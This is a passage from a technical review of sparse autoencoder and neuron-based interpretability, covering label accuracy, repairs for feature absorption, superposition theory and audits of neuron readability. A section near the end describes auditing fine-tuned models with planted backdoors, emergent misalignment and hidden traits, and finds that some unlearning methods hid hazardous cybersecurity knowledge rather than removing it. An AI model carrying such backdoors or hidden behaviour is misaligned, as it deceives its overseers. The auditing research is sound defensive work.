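A label can also misdescribe a feature that fires. Labellers often rely on the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly, but an investigator who lists the features active on one token will see many weak activations. Smith and colleagues report that weak activations often don't seem interpretable. They also note that when you enter an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, not all the features that activate have a clear explanation. The investigator should therefore read excerpts in which the feature was about as strong as in her own text, not only the top ones.

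Labels can also be too broad. When Tian and colleagues added automatic labels to the prompts used to generate their test texts, the texts activated the features less often than texts generated from excerpts alone. They believe some labels were too general and imprecise.

Developers usually judge a dictionary's labels by the average score over all features, which can hide a few important features that are uninterpretable. Smith and colleagues give an extreme example, a dictionary in which nearly all features stand for particular word pairs and a few uninterpretable ones reconstruct everything else. Its average score would be very high, even though those few features do most of the reconstruction.

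They therefore propose weighting each feature's score sᵢ by pᵢ, the share of tokens on which it fires:

weighted score = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Suppose 990 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9 for interpretability, while 10 features each fire on 50% of tokens and score 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.89, but the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.23. An average token activates about six of these features, and five of them are uninterpretable, so the weighted score better describes what an investigator sees when she inspects a token. Smith and colleagues found that in real SAEs, too, features that fire more often tend to be less interpretable.

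Neither kind of average can be used to tell whether a particular label is right. Small differences in average scores also mean little. Chanin trained four variants of the same SAE design with three random seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures, not including label accuracy, reliably distinguished the variants.

### Repairs and their measured effect

The best-tested repair for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, whose loss adds up the reconstruction errors of its nested dictionaries:

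L = Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

where ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features only. Bussmann and colleagues used five sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536. Suppose "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" only in the largest. If the general feature switched off on "short", the smallest dictionary would have to reconstruct that word without any feature for its first letter, and the loss would rise. The researchers compared SAEs with 40 active features per token on Gemma 2 2B:

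| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. Shi and colleagues note that Matryoshka was the only design in *SAEBench* whose absorption did not get worse in larger dictionaries. But according to *SAEBench*, it is often no better than other designs when more than 200 features are active. Tian and colleagues found that its sensitivity falls in larger dictionaries, as it does in every other design they tested. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that this kind of training doesn't fully resolve the faults of SAEs.

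Matryoshka SAEs have had mixed results on artificial data. Their features matched the true ones best among five designs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, which contain hierarchies, but they recovered almost none of the true directions on Korznikov and colleagues' simpler data, which have no hierarchies. The design may help mainly when the concepts form a hierarchy.

It also makes hedging worse, because the inner dictionaries are small. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving them less weight in the loss, so that hedging and absorption partly cancel out. On artificial data with one general and three specific concepts, the right weight gave an almost perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, reducing the weight by a quarter from each dictionary to the next smaller one improved sparse probing and reduced splitting, but did not eliminate hedging or absorption.

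Jin and colleagues add a penalty for each feature equal to the square root of the sum of its squared strengths over a batch of texts. If one feature represents a concept with strength 1 in 100 texts, the penalty is √100 = 10. If two features cover 50 texts each, it is 2√50, or about 14.1, although L0 and L1 are the same in both cases. The penalty applies only to features with similar directions, so it doesn't push unrelated concepts together. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. The penalty's mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88% of the absorption cases they checked. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the patterns of words that occur together in the training text. This reduced absorption in two models and narrowed but didn't close the gap to probes on out-of-distribution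 tests.

To get rid of uninterpretable features that fire very often, Smith and colleagues changed the sparsity penalty of JumpReLU SAEs. L0 depends only on the sum of the firing rates pᵢ, so one feature that fires on 10% of tokens costs as much as ten that each fire on 1%. The new penalty is proportional to

Σ (pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀)

where p₀ sets the rate at which the extra cost becomes important. With p₀ = 10%, the single frequent feature costs 0.20 and the ten rarer ones cost 0.11 together. The change removed most features that fired on more than about 10% of tokens, at a small cost in reconstruction. Frequency-weighted label scores stayed about the same or improved. But the researchers were unsure whether this was a real improvement. Some frequent features may be meaningful, and the penalty may just break an uninterpretable feature into several rarer ones that are no easier to understand. They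 did not test the new SAEs on detection or steering.

For the cutoff problem in TopK SAEs, Huang and colleagues train on pairs of a text x and its paraphrase x′. For each feature i that is active on x, they add the penalty

max(0, γ − (aᵢ(x′) − B(x′)))

where aᵢ(x′) is the feature's score on the paraphrase, B(x′) is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cutoff, and γ is the desired margin. On GPT-2 texts that they had not used for choosing the method or its settings, sensitivity for the rarer features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction. A cruder method that widened the gap at the cutoff for every text quadrupled the reconstruction error and made sensitivity worse.

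The repair worked less well on newer models. It raised sensitivity from 0.929 to 0.946 on Qwen 2.5 1.5B but lowered it slightly on Gemma 2 9B, from 0.647 to 0.639. Gemma's SAE had far fewer inputs with scores near the cutoff, so the method had less to fix, and Gemma's low sensitivity must have another cause. Even on GPT-2, the rarer features still missed almost half of the paraphrases after the repair.

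None of these repairs guarantees that a dictionary contains the concept an auditor needs. Smith and colleagues had not combined their frequency penalty with Matryoshka training, so it is unclear whether the gains from the two methods would add together. Huang and colleagues also leave open whether more sensitive features make investigations more successful.

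## Theory: whether a learned dictionary is needed at all

Repairing a dictionary is worthwhile only if investigators need one. The usual argument that they do starts with neurons, the hidden units of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each transformer layer. Researchers first hoped to read a model neuron by neuron, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Under the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model has more concepts than neurons. If so, a single neuron's activity doesn't show which concept is present, and investigators need a trained, sparse decomposition to separate the concepts.

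Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network that Anthropic trained to remember 400 features with only 30 neurons, so it could not give each feature its own neuron. Even if large language models also have to represent more features than they have neurons, training for sparsity may not recover their concepts.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

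In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether there is one right dictionary. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues took two SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 and added features from the larger to the smaller. A new feature that lowers the reconstruction error carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raises the error duplicates information already there, which is then counted twice. In the example they plot, features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error. They went from 768 features to 12,288 in four steps, and every step added new information, so the smaller dictionaries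 were incomplete.

A "meta-SAE" is a second SAE trained on the feature directions of the first, to test whether those features can be broken down further. One meta-SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of the parts it found resembled features in smaller SAEs.

Sparsity favours such compounds, as it favoured "French legal text" in the contract example. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. Describing a blue square takes two features from a dictionary of those six, but only one from a larger dictionary with all nine combinations. Enlarging a dictionary therefore makes it more complete but less atomic.

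The argument assumes that the sparsest description uses the model's own units, and the blue square shows that it may not. But a meta-SAE also relies on sparsity. The Einstein direction may resemble those for "scientist" and "Germany" because the concepts are related, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model builds Einstein out of these parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise SAE users to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task, and people who want canonical units to look for another method.

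### New combinations of known concepts

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (March 2026) accepts superposition and concludes that both linear probes and SAEs should fail when familiar concepts occur in new combinations. Its central point is that a model can represent a concept as a direction that no linear probe can read reliably.

For example, suppose concepts A, B and C have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and each is either absent or present with strength 1. An investigator trains a probe for C on texts that contain one concept each. The probe adds the two coordinates of the activation and predicts C if the sum exceeds 1.2. It classifies all of these texts correctly, since C gives 1.4 and the others give 1. But a text that contains both A and B has the activation (1, 1), which sums to 2, so the probe wrongly predicts C.

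A different linear probe wouldn't solve the problem. The activation for C lies inside the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are all activations without C. Any straight line that puts C on the positive side also puts at least one corner there. Someone who knew the three directions could still identify C, because no other combination of present concepts adds up to (0.6, 0.8).

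The paper estimates how many dimensions an activation needs before each approach works. If k out of N concepts are present, then, leaving out constant factors, the requirements are

nonlinear method: k ln(N/k)

linear method: (k² / ln k) ln(N/k)

With a million concepts and 100 present at once, these come to about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. A typical model has about 4,096, which is enough for the first but far too few for the second. The missing constants could change both figures a lot.

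An SAE is nonlinear, so in principle it could succeed where a probe fails. One test of this used artificial activations built from 50 to 10,000 known concepts, with certain combinations withheld from training. For example, concept 1 occurred with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 occurred together only in the test. An algorithm that was given the true directions and searched for a sparse combination of them for each activation reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. When it had to learn the directions, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

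The researchers then kept the SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the search algorithm. This hardly improved the results, so the main problem was the directions the SAE had learned. The search algorithm also learned poor directions at scale. With 5,000 concepts, their cosine similarity with the true ones was only about 0.25. The paper's proposed remedy is therefore a better method for learning large dictionaries, which no one has developed yet.

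On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the search algorithm beat a TopK SAE by an average of 1.2 percentage points and a probe on raw activations by 0.2. (The paper's tie at 92.21% between SAE features and raw activations seems to come from the much smaller Pythia-70M, although a caption attributes it to Gemma.) These tests used familiar kinds of text, because no public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts in natural language. The predicted failure of probes is therefore untested on real text, and it depends on superposition being severe. DeepMind's linear probe for harmful intent stayed almost perfect on jailbreaks that weren't in its training data, so the predicted failure didn't occur for that concept.

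### The claim that neurons are already readable

In autumn 2026, several researchers attacked the argument for dictionaries at an earlier point, the claim that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In current models, a neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream x, multiplies them, and adds a fixed direction w to the stream in proportion to the result:

a = σ(g · x)(u · x), contribution = a w

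Here g, u and w are learned vectors, and σ brings most negative values close to zero. So a neuron has a strength and a direction, like an SAE feature, but it is part of the model's own computation. Because the value a can be positive or negative, researchers often count each neuron as two units, called *poles*.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata helped find the best-known example, in which a car feature in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata re-examined the example and found that no later part of the network recovered the car feature from those neurons. The model's last layer had also seemed too mixed to interpret. After Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, but the same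 size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, rather than the combinations of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

For language models the evidence is more preliminary. In audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Two projects from 2023 found neurons much less interpretable. The median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining difficulty in interpreting neurons to those that branch out from one meaning. For example, a neuron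 for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and sea voyages, which an auditor could count as one job or three.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion study, offer firmer measures from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

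- **Sparsity.** Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- **Number of roles.** They traced what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these roles. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- **Prediction.** AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. With it, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

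The 95% is inflated because random texts contain few near misses, a problem that also affects the scores of SAE feature labels. The 73% is more impressive because the simulated activations had to replace the neuron's real activations inside the model, though it applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons write to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Its automatic description, based on the inputs, doesn't include the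 name. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

That figure counts only simultaneous mixing. A neuron that serves one purpose in legal texts and another in code would not count as mixed, but an auditor who saw it fire would still have to work out which purpose applied. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts seem to be spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly represent related concepts, so an investigator can still interpret them.

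### Neurons as detectors, steering directions and audit leads

If neurons are this readable, investigators should be able to use them in place of a dictionary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested this on open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automatically generated descriptions and the words they promoted. No step required labelled examples or a trained dictionary.

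The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The most useful comparison for neurons chosen this way is with SAE features chosen by their labels, which did poorly in AxBench, though on a different test. For steering, the neurons' output directions worked about as well as trained methods.

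Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original versions. The models had planted faults, including backdoors (bad behaviour that a particular trigger sets off), emergent misalignment, and traits learned from seemingly unrelated data. The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviour and helped an auditor find it. Crosscoders have to learn which features the two models share, but fine-tuning leaves every neuron in its place, so the investigator already knows which neurons to compare. The method requires the original model, and it was tested here on deliberately planted faults.

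A final case study examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This is a practical use, and a developer could check the result by trying to recover the knowledge.

### Comparing neurons with learned features

The closest comparison is *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026). A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input through a sparse dictionary. For each feature in 13 public transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a neuron that reads and writes in nearly the same directions. In late layers, features that matched a neuron made up a modest part of most dictionaries but usually accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. In Gemma 3 27B, they were 37% of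 the features and 83% of the activity.

Copies of neurons were also more likely to reappear with another random seed. The table gives the results for transcoders trained on one layer of Gemma 3 4B:

| Features in the dictionary | Found again with another seed | Of these, copies of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

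The layer has 10,240 neurons and 20,480 poles, two for each neuron. A million-feature dictionary therefore contained only slightly more reproducible features than the layer has poles.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested detection on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, using the single best neuron or transcoder feature for each. Neurons matched or beat transcoder features in all eight models, with average AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86 for neurons and 0.76 to 0.85 for transcoder features. Replacing the full MLP with only its strongest neurons and a trained linear correction also changed the model's predictions less than replacing it with a transcoder, even though the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. Part of what a transcoder reconstructs apparently makes little difference to what the model does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that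 MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

Dictionary features did better than neurons on very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the best detector and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. Dictionary features passed for 75.6% of the phrases and neurons for almost none, although the neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988. A unit can therefore score well as a detector of a phrase while representing something else. But the advantage depends on the dictionary. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder passed for only 2.6% of phrases and a Matryoshka version for 21.7%. The neurons of a newer model, Gemma 4 26B, passed for 20.1%.

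Dictionary features can also combine neurons usefully. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons become active, but each has several meanings and none is specific to red. Transcoder features that mix two to four neurons isolate the colour. The researchers are unsure how far the model itself uses such combinations.

Most of this evidence concerns transcoders, while the audits in Anthropic's game and AuditBench used SAEs. An SAE on the residual stream also decomposes what attention and earlier layers have added to it. It could learn one feature for a concept that dozens of neurons in different layers represent together. An investigator working with neurons would have to identify that group herself.

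### Scale, architecture and choice of text

The sparsity result from Goodfire may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit its rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models. An explanation involving 286,000 neurons per token is far too long to read, so an investigator would still need attribution to pick out the few that matter for her question.

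The model that Tigges and colleagues studied is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. This sorting may be part of why the neurons look selective. In two other such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of group depends much less on the token. Goodfire's 7.8% figure also leaves out one group that is always switched on. With that group included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons.

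Descriptions of neurons may also fail on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on jailbreaks, nonsense, strange tokens and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, because interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour. The post also suggests that an explanation should predict behaviour better than reading the prompt does. SAEs, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles all failed a similar test in Karvonen and colleagues' study, so neurons should be tested this way too.

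### A result that would favour dictionaries

Readable labels and good reconstruction don't show that a learned dictionary is needed, since partly random dictionaries also do well on many such tests. A feature that adds something should reappear with another random seed, and no single neuron or small, easily found group of neurons should match it. Ablating it should also change the model's behaviour more than ablating the best neurons does, for the same amount of damage to unrelated answers. The features for two-word phrases have no such match among the neurons, but nobody has shown that they matter for a fault.

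The decisive experiment for auditing would give some auditors neurons and others an SAE on the same models, with equally good labels and the same budget. The models would include both healthy ones and ones with faults that arose naturally. If the SAE group found more faults without raising more false alarms, the dictionary would be worth training. The first features to examine might be those that are not copies of neurons, which made up about 11,500 of the 22,000 reproducible features in Shabalin and Piotrowski's largest transcoder.
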